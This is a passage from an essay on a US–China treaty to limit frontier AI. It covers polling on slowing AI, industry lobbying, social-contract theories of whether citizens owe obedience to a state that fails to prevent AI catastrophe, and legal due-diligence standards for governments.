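Other researchers doubt that voters are so strict. In a 2011 study of past crises, Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard concluded that leaders seldom make threats clear enough to trap themselves, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it is consistent. That is a serious problem for an AI treaty, because a president could justify leaving it by saying that China was cheating. Leeds also found that major powers broke alliances more often than other states, which is a reason to doubt promises from both the United States and China. None of these studies tested promises to limit a technology.

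The end of New START is a closer comparison. In a January 2026 poll, 87% of 1,000 registered voters, and 86% of the Republicans among them, said the United States should accept Russia's offer to keep the nuclear limits for at least another year. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which campaigns to reduce nuclear dangers, reported the poll in *Americans across party lines want the U.S. to keep nuclear limits*. The treaty expired a month after the poll, so the administration evidently didn't expect voters to punish it.

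In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties, and it doesn't defy the Communist Party's leaders. China abolished presidential term limits in 2018, so a promise from Xi could outlast several American presidents. But outsiders can't easily see who would punish him for breaking it. Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that autocrats can face audience costs too, if other members of the elite are able to remove them. Xi has concentrated power, which probably makes him harder to remove.

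China's record also gives Washington some reason for doubt. In 2015 Xi and Obama each promised that their governments would not steal trade secrets through hacking. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. Beijing can point to the Iran deal, or to the Paris climate agreement, which the United States has joined and left twice.

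### Governing the companies

The American government would also have to restrain some of the country's most valuable companies. Barnett expects them to lobby against restraint, partly because their leaders tend to believe in advanced AI and stand to gain enormously from it. He adds that the companies could use their own AI systems to sway the public, and cites a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics.

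The AI industry is divided over regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. A company that would slow down if its competitors did has much more reason to support a treaty than one that expects to win the race.

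Governments' lack of information about their own AI companies may be a bigger obstacle than lobbying. Officials often learn what an unreleased model can do only from its developer, and a government in that position can't honestly assure a rival that its companies are following the rules. Barnett would require developers to report model capabilities, incidents and chip stocks. He also suggests placing permanent inspectors in AI companies, as American regulators do at nuclear power plants.

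Beijing has more direct power over its companies. In 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group's stock market debut, which would have been the world's largest, days before it was due. But China is counting on AI companies for economic growth, and its officials also need the companies' expertise.

### How many people want AI slowed?

Most Americans (64%) think AI is moving too fast, and only 8% think it is moving too slowly, according to an Associated Press-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll released on 30 September, found that 47% wanted companies to slow down and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. Both polls followed a summer of alarming incidents, so public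 concern might fall as the news fades.

Voters support rules more than a complete halt. *The AI Safety Majority* reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, which advocates AI safety measures. Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. When the only alternative was no rules at all, they preferred a temporary ban by 63% to 17%. A politician could therefore cite the survey as evidence of public support for either side of the debate over a ban.

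Opinion in five other rich countries looks similar. In September 2026, the firm Public First, polling for the news outlet Politico, asked people to choose between pausing AI to reduce its risks and continuing in the hope of significant benefits. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, with Canada, France, Spain and the United States in between, according to the Greek report *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (To Pontiki, 2026). Between 30% and 40% wanted to continue. The firm surveyed more than 2,000 people in each country, according to the Ukrainian-language site Irtafax.

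The most detailed survey on superintelligence was paid for by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. In *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 64% of the 2,000 American adults polled in September and October 2025 said that "superhuman AI" should never be developed, or only once people had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. That includes 30% who said never. Respondents first read a description that mentioned enormous possible benefits, but also said that many researchers believe AI could advance from expert to superhuman level within months or even weeks. Many experts would dispute that timing, and it may have frightened people.

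Evidence from China is much thinner. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 1,000 people there in January 2026, but asked about military uses of AI rather than a pause. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. But people who like current AI products may still oppose superintelligence, and online surveys in China tend to miss poorer and rural people. So it is hard to say whether the Chinese public would welcome a treaty.

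### When the question mentions a rival

When asked to choose, most Americans put safety ahead of winning the AI race. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (The Straits Times) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll that made respondents pick between the two. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a similar Fox News question that named China. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (Swartz, 2026), most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if that might give China the lead.

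When a question doesn't force that choice, many people also want their country to lead in AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans wanted AI slowed down, and that most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) asked about leadership without mentioning any downside.

International cooperation is more divisive. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which voters split almost evenly on whether to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, and six in ten Republicans preferred to act independently. But a week earlier, Republican voters had overwhelmingly backed a deal with China in the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours regulation.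 The poll question included the claim that Trump could "force them to agree to American rules on artificial intelligence".

| Question | Poll and date | Sample | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would slowing AI be good or bad? | Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026, in The Straits Times | 1,277 adults | Good 55%, bad 13% |
| Which matters more, safe development or staying ahead of the world? | The same poll | The same | Safe 73%, ahead 23% |
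| Careful development, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China? | Fox News, December 2025, in Balara | Registered voters | Careful, 8 in 10; rapid, 2 in 10 |
| How important is it that the US leads in AI? | Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 adults | Extremely or very 43%, not too or not at all 22% |
| Is competing with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI? | Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 adults | Good 59%, bad 19% |
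| Coordinate AI regulation with other countries, or act independently? | Fox News, May 2026, in Balara | 1,002 registered voters | Coordinate 51%, independently 49% |
| Should Trump negotiate American rules on AI with China? | Americans for Responsible Innovation, May 2026 | 750 Republican voters | Support 77%, oppose 9% |

These polls used different samples, so the gaps between them don't measure the effect of wording alone. An older poll for America's New Majority Project, a group with Republican ties, asked the same people twice. After they had considered the threat of China becoming the leader in AI, 33% wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible. The sponsor calls this a 14% increase, presumably meaning percentage points. The poll also found that 74% didn't trust China's Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI, though this distrust might make voters want stricter inspections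 rather than no treaty.

It also isn't clear what people mean by keeping the lead. In Pew's survey, 36% thought China was ahead and only 12% thought the United States was, although most specialists would say the reverse.

### Is that a mandate?

A favourable poll shows that a treaty might find support, but the people who answered haven't authorised anything. None of the questions in the table mentioned Chinese inspectors in American data centres or a ban on some kinds of research. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked a more demanding question, whether respondents' countries should cooperate on global problems "even if this reduces" national sovereignty, but it didn't ask about a particular AI treaty. Many people also haven't made up their minds. In July 2026, 40% of Americans said they didn't know enough to weigh AI's risks against its benefits (El Baz and Bach, *Americans Say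 AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks*, 2026).

Citizens' assemblies try to fix this by giving ordinary people time and expert advice. In 2023 a panel of 11 people, recruited to follow events around Britain's AI safety summit, called for a global body to govern AI, but a group that small can't represent a country. In 2024 Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen residents to discuss the EU's AI policy. Neither group worked through the terms of a treaty limiting frontier training.

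Elections can give a government real authority only if the parties offer a choice and enough voters care about it. Few Americans think either party is better at handling AI, according to the Associated Press-NORC poll. In Gallup's regular surveys during 2025, at most about 1% of Americans named technology as the country's most important problem. That share may well have grown since, but people can worry about AI without basing their vote on it.

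Suppose 60% of voters favour a treaty and 40% oppose it. If 2% of the supporters would change their vote over the issue, a senator who backs the treaty gains 1.2% of the electorate. If 8% of the opponents would do the same, perhaps because their jobs or investments depend on AI, the senator loses 3.2%. A senator who wants to be re-elected would then vote against a treaty that most voters want.

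## Do citizens owe obedience to a state that cannot protect them?

Suppose talks between the United States and China fail, both countries race to develop AI, and the risk of mass death from it keeps rising. The police still answer calls and the courts still sit. An American who blames her government might say that it has lost the consent of the governed, and she could mean any of four things.

A citizen who says that a state has lost the consent of the governed by failing to protect them might mean that she no longer has a duty to obey the law, and so is entitled to stop paying taxes. She might mean that the government no longer has the right to force anyone to pay. She might mean that people are now entitled to resist, whether by blocking the entrance to a data centre or by replacing the system of government. Or she might mean only that people have stopped trusting their leaders, which a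 poll could measure.

A duty to obey the law, a duty not to resist the police, public trust in a government and that government's right to use force can each exist without the others. Someone who has no duty to obey a foolish law on Sunday trading would still be wrong to fight the police over it, and a government that hardly anyone trusts may still have the right to stop a murderer. So philosophers can agree that a state should protect its people and still disagree about what follows when it doesn't.

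### Hobbes and the guns on the frontier

Hobbes made his case for obedience in *Leviathan*, published as nearly a decade of civil war was ending in England. He thought that people without a common power to keep them in awe live in a war of everyone against everyone. They escape it by agreeing with one another to obey a sovereign, either one person or an assembly, and to treat everything the sovereign does as their own act, so a subject who accuses the sovereign of injustice is accusing himself.

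Hobbes argues in *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, chapter 21 of the book, that under this agreement people obey in return for protection, so their duty lasts "as long, and no longer, than the power lasteth" that can protect them. He reasons that nobody can give up the right to defend himself when no one else can protect him.

It isn't obvious whether a standing risk ends the duty to obey or whether order has to collapse first. Hobbes's chapter 13, *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, seems at first to support the view that risk is enough. He counts as war any period in which people are known to be willing to fight, even if no one is fighting, just as bad weather is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. If danger alone can count as war, perhaps it can also count as a failure of protection, even before anyone dies.

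But Hobbes considered a similar danger later in the same chapter and decided otherwise. Kings, he wrote, are always in a posture of war, with their weapons pointed at each other, guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. Yet their subjects can still work and trade, so they don't suffer the misery of life without government. In chapter 29, *Of Those Things That Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution of a Commonwealth*, he argued that a war dissolves the state only when the enemy has won a final victory and the state's forces can no longer fight.

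On this reading, American and Chinese citizens would owe obedience throughout an AI race. If the risk of catastrophe were 1% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 years would be about 40%. Their duty to obey would still be as strong in the fiftieth year as in the first, provided that order had held.

A follower of Hobbes could answer that Hobbes tolerated the frontier guns because farmers could plough behind them. That reason would no longer hold if fear of AI stopped people from building businesses or training for careers. Chapter 30, *Of the Office of the Sovereign Representative*, also defines the people's safety as more than "bare preservation", but the sovereign answers only to God for providing it. And a citizen who withdrew her obedience would need a better protector to obey instead, and there might not be one.

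Hobbes let subjects refuse some orders. A man may disobey a command to kill himself or to go without food or medicine. A soldier may sometimes refuse to fight if he sends a capable substitute, though not when the country's defence needs everyone who can bear arms. An engineer ordered to work on a military AI system that she expected to kill her might have a similar excuse, as long as others could do the job. But she would have no right to sabotage the project to save her neighbours, because Hobbes allowed nobody to resist the state in defence of someone else.

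This theory releases people from obedience too late to help them. Hobbes advised survivors of a conquest to save themselves by submitting to the victor, but a catastrophe caused by AI may leave few survivors and nobody to submit to. Hobbes would reply that if people could decide for themselves when protection had failed, civil war would return. That is a serious worry, but his own test requires people to notice for themselves that protection has ended, because he appointed no one to tell them.

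### Locke's trustees

John Locke, writing a generation later, thought a government gets its power from the people's consent and holds that power in trust. The people set up the government to preserve their property, a word he used for lives and liberties as well as possessions.

Locke explained consent in *Of the Beginning of Political Societies*. Someone who expressly agrees to join a society becomes a permanent member, unless the government dissolves or a public act excludes them. Everyone else consents tacitly by enjoying some part of the country, even if they only lodge there for a week or travel on the highway. Tacit consent creates a duty to obey that "begins and ends with the enjoyment", so a person can end it by leaving.

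It follows that a citizen's tacit consent doesn't lapse when her government handles AI badly, and she owes obedience for as long as she uses the roads. Leaving would end the duty, but it might not make her any safer. Moving from California to Portugal can help her escape bad taxes but not a superintelligence that nobody controls.

The trust gives citizens a stronger claim. In the last chapter of the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke listed several ways a government can dissolve from within. One is neglect, when the executive abandons its duties so completely that nobody can enforce the laws. A government that failed to get an AI treaty but kept its courts running would not have abandoned its duties that completely.

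Breach of trust fits better. Rulers lose their power if, through ambition, fear or folly, they try to gain absolute power over the people's lives or to put it "into the hands of any other". A government that, for fear of losing to China, let a company build a system able to dominate everyone would come close to this. But letting something happen may not count as trying to do it.

Locke gave some support to the view that a state's neglect can end its citizens' duty to obey. He quoted William Barclay, who defended absolute monarchy but admitted that a king who set out to destroy his kingdom would cease to be king. Barclay's examples were Nero, who reportedly planned to burn Rome, and Caligula, who wished that its people had a single neck so that he could kill them all at once. Locke read Barclay as conceding much more than this: that neglect of the public good is evidence of such a plan, or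 at least a sufficient reason to resist.

Locke also argued that people have a right to prevent tyranny as well as to escape it, because telling them that they may free themselves once they are in chains is "rather mockery than relief". The same reasoning seems to apply to a preventable catastrophe. But when critics objected that such a right would encourage constant rebellion, Locke answered that people put up with great mistakes and many bad laws, and rise only when a long train of abuses has made their rulers' intentions plain.

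With AI, it is hard for citizens to keep a right to prevent harm while also being patient with their government's mistakes, because the first great mistake might kill them before a long train of abuses builds up. But if they act sooner, they will sometimes overthrow a decent government over a danger that never existed.

Locke left it to the people as a whole to decide whether a government has forfeited its power. If it has, the power returns to society, which can set up a new legislature. Ten activists who wreck a data centre cannot claim that power, because they are not society as a whole. But Locke also wrote that each person must judge whether a ruler has made war on him, which gives individuals more scope to resist than he may have intended.

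Locke's argument is weakest where he claims that travelling on a highway counts as consent to the government. If it does, people consent to every government that has roads, including the worst tyrannies, and it is hard to see what their consent could justify.

### Was there any consent to lose?

David Hume pressed this objection in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He accepted that the first governments must have rested on consent, since people are too nearly equal in strength for anything else to have brought them together. But that was long ago, and almost every government he knew of had begun with conquest or usurpation. Most people also believed they owed allegiance by birth, so he thought it absurd to say they had chosen it.

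They also could not easily leave. Hume argued that a poor artisan who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no real choice of country. To say he consents by staying, Hume wrote, is like saying that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep accepts the captain's authority by remaining aboard, when his only alternative is to jump into the sea.

Hume thought people should obey the state because society could not survive if they didn't. In his *Treatise of Human Nature* he concluded that this duty ends when a government becomes intolerable, because the reason for obeying has gone. Applied to AI, his argument depends on whether disobedience would make things better. A government weakened by a mass refusal to pay taxes would probably be worse at inspecting laboratories and bargaining with China. So by Hume's reasoning, citizens would usually have to keep obeying a state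 that had failed them badly, unless they could realistically replace it with a better one.

Hume's argument explains why people in general should obey, but it explains less well why any particular person should. If an American withholds $5,000 in tax, she cuts federal revenue by about a billionth, and society will survive. The natural reply is that she leaves others to carry her share, but that is an argument from fairness, and it gives her a duty to pay only if the scheme treats her fairly in return.

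In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the American philosopher A. John Simmons agreed with Locke that consent would create a duty to obey but argued, like Hume, that few people have given it. Silence can count as consent when a chairman asks a meeting for objections, because everyone knows what is happening and can easily speak up. Living in the country where you were born does not meet these conditions. Simmons also rejected attempts to base the duty on gratitude or fairness, and concluded that most people have no general duty to obey the law, even in a good state.

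A state that failed to prevent mass death would then lose no authority over most of its citizens, because it had none. The main exceptions are people who made a real promise, such as soldiers and naturalised citizens who have sworn an oath, and who would therefore have some consent to withdraw. People would still have ordinary moral reasons not to kill, steal or wreck useful institutions.

Simmons distinguished a state's legitimacy, its right to rule a particular person, from its justification, which depends on whether it does enough good to be worth having. Letting a catastrophe happen would badly damage a state's justification. Because Simmons bases legitimacy on consent, his view implies that Denmark has no more right to rule most of its people than a murderous dictatorship has, which many critics find hard to accept. Simmons could answer that Denmark is vastly better justified. That seems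 true, but if so, most of what people care about when they ask whether a government has failed them has little to do with consent.

### An agreement that nobody made

Several philosophers have replaced actual consent with the question of what people could or would agree to. Immanuel Kant wrote in 1793 that the original contract was an idea for testing laws, not an event in history. A law passes Kant's test if a whole people could agree to it, even if they would refuse when asked.

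That gives governments a great deal of room. In Kant's own example, citizens who think a war unnecessary can't call the tax for it unjust, because the war might be unavoidable and they are not entitled to decide that it isn't. A government could defend an AI race the same way. Kant also denied that subjects could ever rightfully resist, even if the ruler broke the contract, although he wanted them to be free to criticise the ruler in print. He thought states have a duty to leave their lawless condition and form a federation to keep the peace. So on his view, a government that refused even to negotiate over AI would be doing wrong, but its people could only criticise it and would still have to obey.

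John Rawls asked in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Behind this veil of ignorance, a person wouldn't know whether she would own shares in an AI company, recover from cancer because of its discoveries, or die in a catastrophe it caused. Rawls meant the method for choosing basic principles, so using it to judge AI policy extends it beyond his purpose.

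He thought it reasonable to guard against the worst outcome when three conditions hold: the probabilities are very uncertain, a safe option already secures most of what matters, and the other options could have intolerable results. An enforceable limit on frontier training might meet all three, although someone dying of an incurable disease would dispute that it secures most of what matters. If the rival country refuses any limit, no option is safe and the rule gives little guidance.

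A state's bad choices wouldn't by themselves cancel its citizens' duty to obey. Rawls argued that people have a natural duty to support reasonably just institutions, whether or not they agreed to them, and that this duty can require them to obey some unjust laws. He allowed civil disobedience that was public and nonviolent, mainly against serious violations of basic liberties or equal opportunity. A protester who blocked a data centre and accepted arrest might be able to justify it on these terms, but she would have to show that a deadly risk counts as this kind of injustice. Armed revolt would be much harder to defend while the state remained reasonably just.

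Ronald Dworkin made the best-known objection to this approach in 1973. He argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one. If you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, that doesn't oblige you to sell it on Tuesday, after you learn that it is a masterpiece. Rawls's method can show at most that a policy is fair. Showing that anyone must obey it takes a further argument, which is why Rawls relied on natural duty.

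In *AI and the Social Contract*, Chung and Schiff (2025) judged how governments use and regulate AI against five social contract theories, including those of Hobbes, Locke and Rawls, and found that it fell short of all five. Many of their examples involve officials using AI, for instance to screen immigrants, so the result doesn't settle what citizens owe a state that fails to keep them alive. But they also point out that AI has a global reach, while most governments' authority ends at the border. An agreement among all Americans that nobody should build superintelligence, whether real or hypothetical, would not bind anyone in China.

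### Orders that help people do what they should

Joseph Raz set a different test in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). An authority is legitimate over a person if following its orders helps her act on the reasons she already has better than relying on her own judgement would. A driver already has a reason not to kill anyone, and traffic laws that help her avoid doing so can be legitimate even if she never agreed to them. Raz made an exception for choices where deciding for yourself matters more than deciding well.

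The result can differ by person and by subject. Suppose a regulator is right 80% of the time about whether a model is dangerous. An engineer who is right 70% of the time should defer to it, but a specialist who is right 90% of the time might not have to, unless having everyone follow the same rule matters more than accuracy. A state whose AI policy was hopeless could therefore lose its authority over AI while keeping it over traffic and food safety.

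Raz's test works best when a government gives bad orders. A government that does nothing about AI gives its citizens no orders on the subject to disobey. By that test, it could let millions of people die without losing authority over anything else.

Stephen Darwall has objected that being helpful doesn't give anyone the right to command. You might get richer by doing whatever a financial expert said, but you wouldn't wrong her by ignoring her. Raz's defenders can reply that political authority usually involves problems that people have to solve together. That reply helps justify obeying a training limit, which is useless unless every company keeps to it, but it doesn't explain why ordinary people should have any say in setting the limit.

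### Fair votes and fatal decisions

Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that a democratic state's authority comes from giving citizens an equal say. People disagree honestly about justice, and everyone's judgement is biased towards their own interests and experience. Giving each person an equal vote treats them as equals in a way they can all see. In his view, someone who ignores the result puts her own judgement above everyone else's, so citizens can have a duty to obey a democratic decision even when it is wrong.

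If American voters chose after a fair debate to race China on AI, those who had voted against it would have a duty to comply, though they could campaign to reverse the decision. That duty would be weaker if officials or companies had hidden the danger from voters. The decision would have no authority over foreigners who faced the same danger, because they had no vote. This account also gives the Chinese government no authority over its own citizens, however well it protects them, because they have no equal say in choosing their leaders.

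Christiano argues that a majority may not take away basic liberties or the equal vote, because its authority depends on treating people as equals. Losing a vote is tolerable partly because there will be another one. A majority that has no right to abolish elections can therefore hardly have the right to run a large risk of killing the electorate, even though a policy that exposed everyone to the same risk would not obviously violate Christiano's limits.

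A defender of Christiano could answer that every defence policy risks lives, and that nuclear deterrence puts whole cities at risk. If majorities may decide on such policies, they may presumably accept some risk from AI as well. The disagreement is then about how much risk is too much, and people disagree in good faith about that too.

### Safety as the first question

The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that a state must keep its people safe to be legitimate, but that safety alone isn't enough. In essays published in 2005, after his death, he called securing order, protection and trust the "first" question of politics, because a society must answer it before it can settle any others, and must keep answering it. Hobbes had thought that answering this question was enough to make a government legitimate. Williams thought that a state must also justify its power to each person under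 it, because a state that keeps order through terror becomes part of the problem it is supposed to solve.

*Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (Mittiga, 2021) develops Williams's idea into a theory with two levels of legitimacy. Foundational legitimacy requires a government to meet its people's essential needs for safety, which includes preventing avoidable catastrophes. Contingent legitimacy requires it to use its power in ways that people can accept. In much of the world today that means democracy and individual rights, though in other periods it meant having a ruler of the right family or religion.

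Unlike Hobbes, Mittiga thinks a standing risk can end a state's legitimacy. A state that is peaceful and well supplied today already lacks foundational legitimacy if a future threat could plausibly overwhelm it at any point. At a minimum, a state must not actively undermine its own future security. A stricter version of the test requires it to be able to respond to critical threats that nobody has identified yet. A government that subsidised a reckless AI race would fail even the minimum requirement.

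Mittiga gives safety priority over democracy when the two conflict in an emergency. He presents this as a warning to act early, not as praise for authoritarian rule. ZNetwork's *Eco authoritarianism or real upgraded democracy* accepts his two levels of legitimacy but argues that the climate crisis calls for more democracy.

Other critics doubt that the two levels are separate. In *Climate Change as Political Catastrophe*, a review of the book in which Mittiga developed the argument, Brinkmann (2025) points out that every society lives with some crime and disorder. Citizens have to judge how much is acceptable, which would make the acceptable level a matter of contingent legitimacy. Suppose one democracy accepts a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 in the hope of faster medical progress and its neighbour refuses. It is hard to say that the first has failed to keep its citizens safe without taking a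 side. Mittiga's case for putting safety first seems stronger when the risk is so high that hardly anyone could accept it.

Brinkmann also thinks much of the argument's force comes from the severity of the disaster Mittiga has in mind, a scarcity so extreme that people can meet their basic needs only by depriving others. A disaster can kill many people without causing such scarcity. Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans, but few people concluded that the government had lost the right to collect taxes.

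Brinkmann's most awkward example for Mittiga is Bangladesh, whose government may want to protect its people from climate change but cannot. Mittiga's formula appears to make that government illegitimate because of a threat it did little to cause. With AI, nearly every country is in Bangladesh's position, since few governments could stop a laboratory in California or Beijing. Mittiga could reply that Bangladesh meets his minimum requirement because it isn't undermining its own security. But then legitimacy would depend on what a government does rather than on whether its people are safe. The AI problem is mostly about relations between states, and according to Brinkmann, Mittiga says little about how states should treat each other.

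Mittiga leaves open whether citizens must still obey an illegitimate government, but his book defends unlawful protest that aims to prevent harm. Brinkmann doubts that such protest prevents much harm. In one case, activists blocked nearly 15% of a day's US crude oil imports, but the oil probably arrived on another day. Shutting down a data centre for an afternoon would probably do as little to slow a months-long training run. Brinkmann is surprised that Mittiga stops at such mild measures. If catastrophe suspends ordinary morality, the argument could also justify sabotage or violence.

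Trust raises a separate problem for Williams and other political realists, who judge a government partly by what its people believe about it. Austrup, in *Realism, Legitimacy, and Climate Change*, argues that an existential threat brings this commitment into conflict with another just as basic to realism. A population can be content with leaders who are taking it towards disaster. It can also lose faith in leaders who are protecting it well, for instance because the protection is expensive and the disaster never comes.

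### The verdicts compared

The table applies each account to the case at the start of this section, in which order holds but people face a serious risk of mass death. It assumes the government could have done more to reduce the risk. Some of these philosophers never considered such a case, so several entries are inferences from their theories.

| Account | Is there still a duty to obey? | Is there still a right to coerce? | May people resist? | Does a loss of public trust matter? |
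|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | Yes, until order collapses | Yes, until order collapses | Only to save their own lives | Only if it destroys the state's power to protect |
| Locke | Yes after honest mistakes, no after a breach of trust | The same | Yes after a breach of trust, if the people act as a whole | Yes, because the people judge whether there was a breach |
| Hume | Yes, unless obeying does more harm than good | The same | Only if the government has become intolerable | Yes, because governments survive on opinion |
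| Simmons | Most people never had one | Not a general one, though anyone may stop serious wrongs | Ordinary morality decides | Not for the right to rule |
| Kant | Yes | Yes | No, but they may criticise | No |
| Rawls | Yes, while institutions are reasonably just | The same | Nonviolently, against serious injustice | Yes, because just institutions need support to last |
| Raz | Yes, where orders still help people act well | Weaker where they don't | The test doesn't settle it | Only if it stops the state from coordinating people |
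| Christiano | Yes, after a fair vote that respects equal rights | The same | Mainly if the vote or equal rights were violated | Yes, at the next election |
| Williams | Left open | In doubt, if the state no longer provides basic safety | Left open | Yes, because a state must justify itself to its people |
| Mittiga | Left open | No, if the state is too exposed to future threats | Some unlawful protest to prevent harm | Yes, because legitimacy depends partly on confidence in future protection |

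## Which failures would count against a government's legitimacy?

If an AI catastrophe happened, how much blame a government deserved would depend on why no treaty had prevented it, even if the death toll were the same in each case. The government might have missed the danger, or found no way to check what its rival was doing. It might never have proposed a treaty, or proposed one that the rival refused, or signed one and cheated.

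### How hard does a government have to try?

Judges often have to decide how much effort a state owed to people it failed to protect. Their standards are a useful guide to what counts as trying, though a government doesn't lose its right to rule by losing such a case.

In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights set out when a state must protect someone from a killer. The authorities violate the right to life if they "knew or ought to have known" of a real and immediate risk to a particular person's life and failed to take reasonable steps within their powers. The duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on them. The case arose after a London schoolteacher obsessed with a pupil shot the boy and killed his father in 1988. The family lost on this point because the police had lacked good evidence that the teacher would kill.

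The danger from AI is not confined to particular people and may not be immediate, so climate change is a closer comparison. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of older Swiss women, who are especially vulnerable to heatwaves. According to Verfassungsblog, the judges read the right to private and family life as including effective protection from climate change's serious effects on life and health. Switzerland had missed its own target for cutting emissions and had not set a national carbon budget. No Swiss policy could have stopped the heatwaves, because the country produces only about 0.1% of the world's greenhouse gases, but the judges required only that reasonable measures would have had a "real prospect" of reducing the harm.

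This precedent has limits. The court decided not to examine the case under the right to life, although Wadud (2024) thinks its broad standard of foreseeable risk matters for that right too. By June 2026 the court had not ruled on the substance of any other country's climate obligations.

In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, held that a state must use all the means reasonably available to it to prevent serious environmental harm, but need not succeed. It must do more when the harm is more likely or more serious. It has to regulate private companies, assess risks and sometimes warn and consult other states. It can't use scientific uncertainty as a reason to disregard "plausible indications" of danger. States must also make good faith efforts to act together, though they don't have to conclude treaties.

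Chatham House's *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025) says the opinion isn't binding, but its two main duties, to prevent harm and to cooperate, are customary law and so apply even to states outside the climate treaties. Both duties concern the environment, and the judges could rely on a scientific consensus that doesn't exist for AI. Another article on Verfassungsblog also points out that due diligence is only a standard for carrying out some other duty. A lawyer who wants to apply it to AI must first show that states have a duty to prevent AI catastrophes.

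*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states have a duty to regulate private AI developers as well as their own projects, and that this duty extends to people abroad whom those developers endanger. The argument combines the right to life with the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the damage could be irreversible.

The argument is plausible but far from settled. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* cites a 2006 World Trade Organization panel, which found that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. Precaution can also support opposite policies. An official who fears Chinese superintelligence could argue that the United States should build its own first as a precaution.

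Lawyers have similar doubts about cyberattacks. The Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations* quotes a 2021 law review article that found only a "minimally intrusive" duty there, with no obligation even to monitor. If the same were true of AI, a government could avoid responsibility by not monitoring. The UN human rights office, by contrast, wants states to check for human rights risks throughout an AI system's life, especially in high-risk public and military uses, according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*.

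Neither the United States nor China belongs to the European Convention on Human Rights or accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. No court is therefore likely to enforce these standards against either government, though they can still help people judge both.

### Five ways to end up without a treaty

The table applies the idea of reasonable effort to each explanation for a missing or broken treaty.

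| What went wrong | What the government could have done | What it still owed alone | Where most of the blame falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody could foresee the danger | Research, but little else | General preparation for disasters | On nobody |
| No treaty could be verified | Pay for better ways to inspect | Rules for its own companies, defences, honest warnings | On the system of states, and on anyone who made verification harder |
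| It never sought a treaty | Propose talks and offer inspections | The same | On the government |
| Its rival refused | Improve the offer and keep it open | The same, without racing more recklessly than it had to | On the rival, if the offer was fair |
| It signed and cheated | Keep its promise | The same, and the truth about what it had done | On the government |

Governments would now find it hard to plead ignorance of the risk. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026 that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* had asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. Governments receive many warnings about disasters that never happen, and they can't reorganise the economy for each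 one, but they can pay people to find out which are serious. Before the Medicare breach, for example, Australia could have required frontier companies to report incidents quickly.

Governments also have a political reason to ignore forecasts. Slate (2023), in *Crisis Government's Legitimacy Paradox*, points out that earlier theories of emergency power justify drastic action by the public's approval afterwards, once people have seen the threat. But if a government acts on a forecast and prevents the disaster, the public never sees the threat. So it seems fairer to judge a government by the evidence it had when it decided. By that standard, a government that ignored a 5% risk would be at fault even if the disaster never happened.

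A government has a better excuse if it could not have verified any treaty, since nobody is obliged to do the impossible. Stoyanova (2024) explains that in human rights law, a state's duty to protect people rests on the idea that acting would have made them safer. But a government may have caused its own inability to verify a treaty. If it refused for ten years to register chips or fund inspection research, it is at fault, like a driver who can't stop because he never repaired his brakes.

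A government without a treaty would still be responsible for dangers at home. Suppose Americans face a 2% yearly risk of catastrophe, and a quarter of that risk comes from accidents that stricter rules for American laboratories would prevent. The lack of a treaty might excuse the government for the other 1.5 percentage points, but not for that half point. Countries without frontier laboratories are responsible for less. The International Court of Justice expects more from states with greater capabilities, so the Netherlands, which can restrict sales of chipmaking machines, would have a greater duty to act than Bangladesh.

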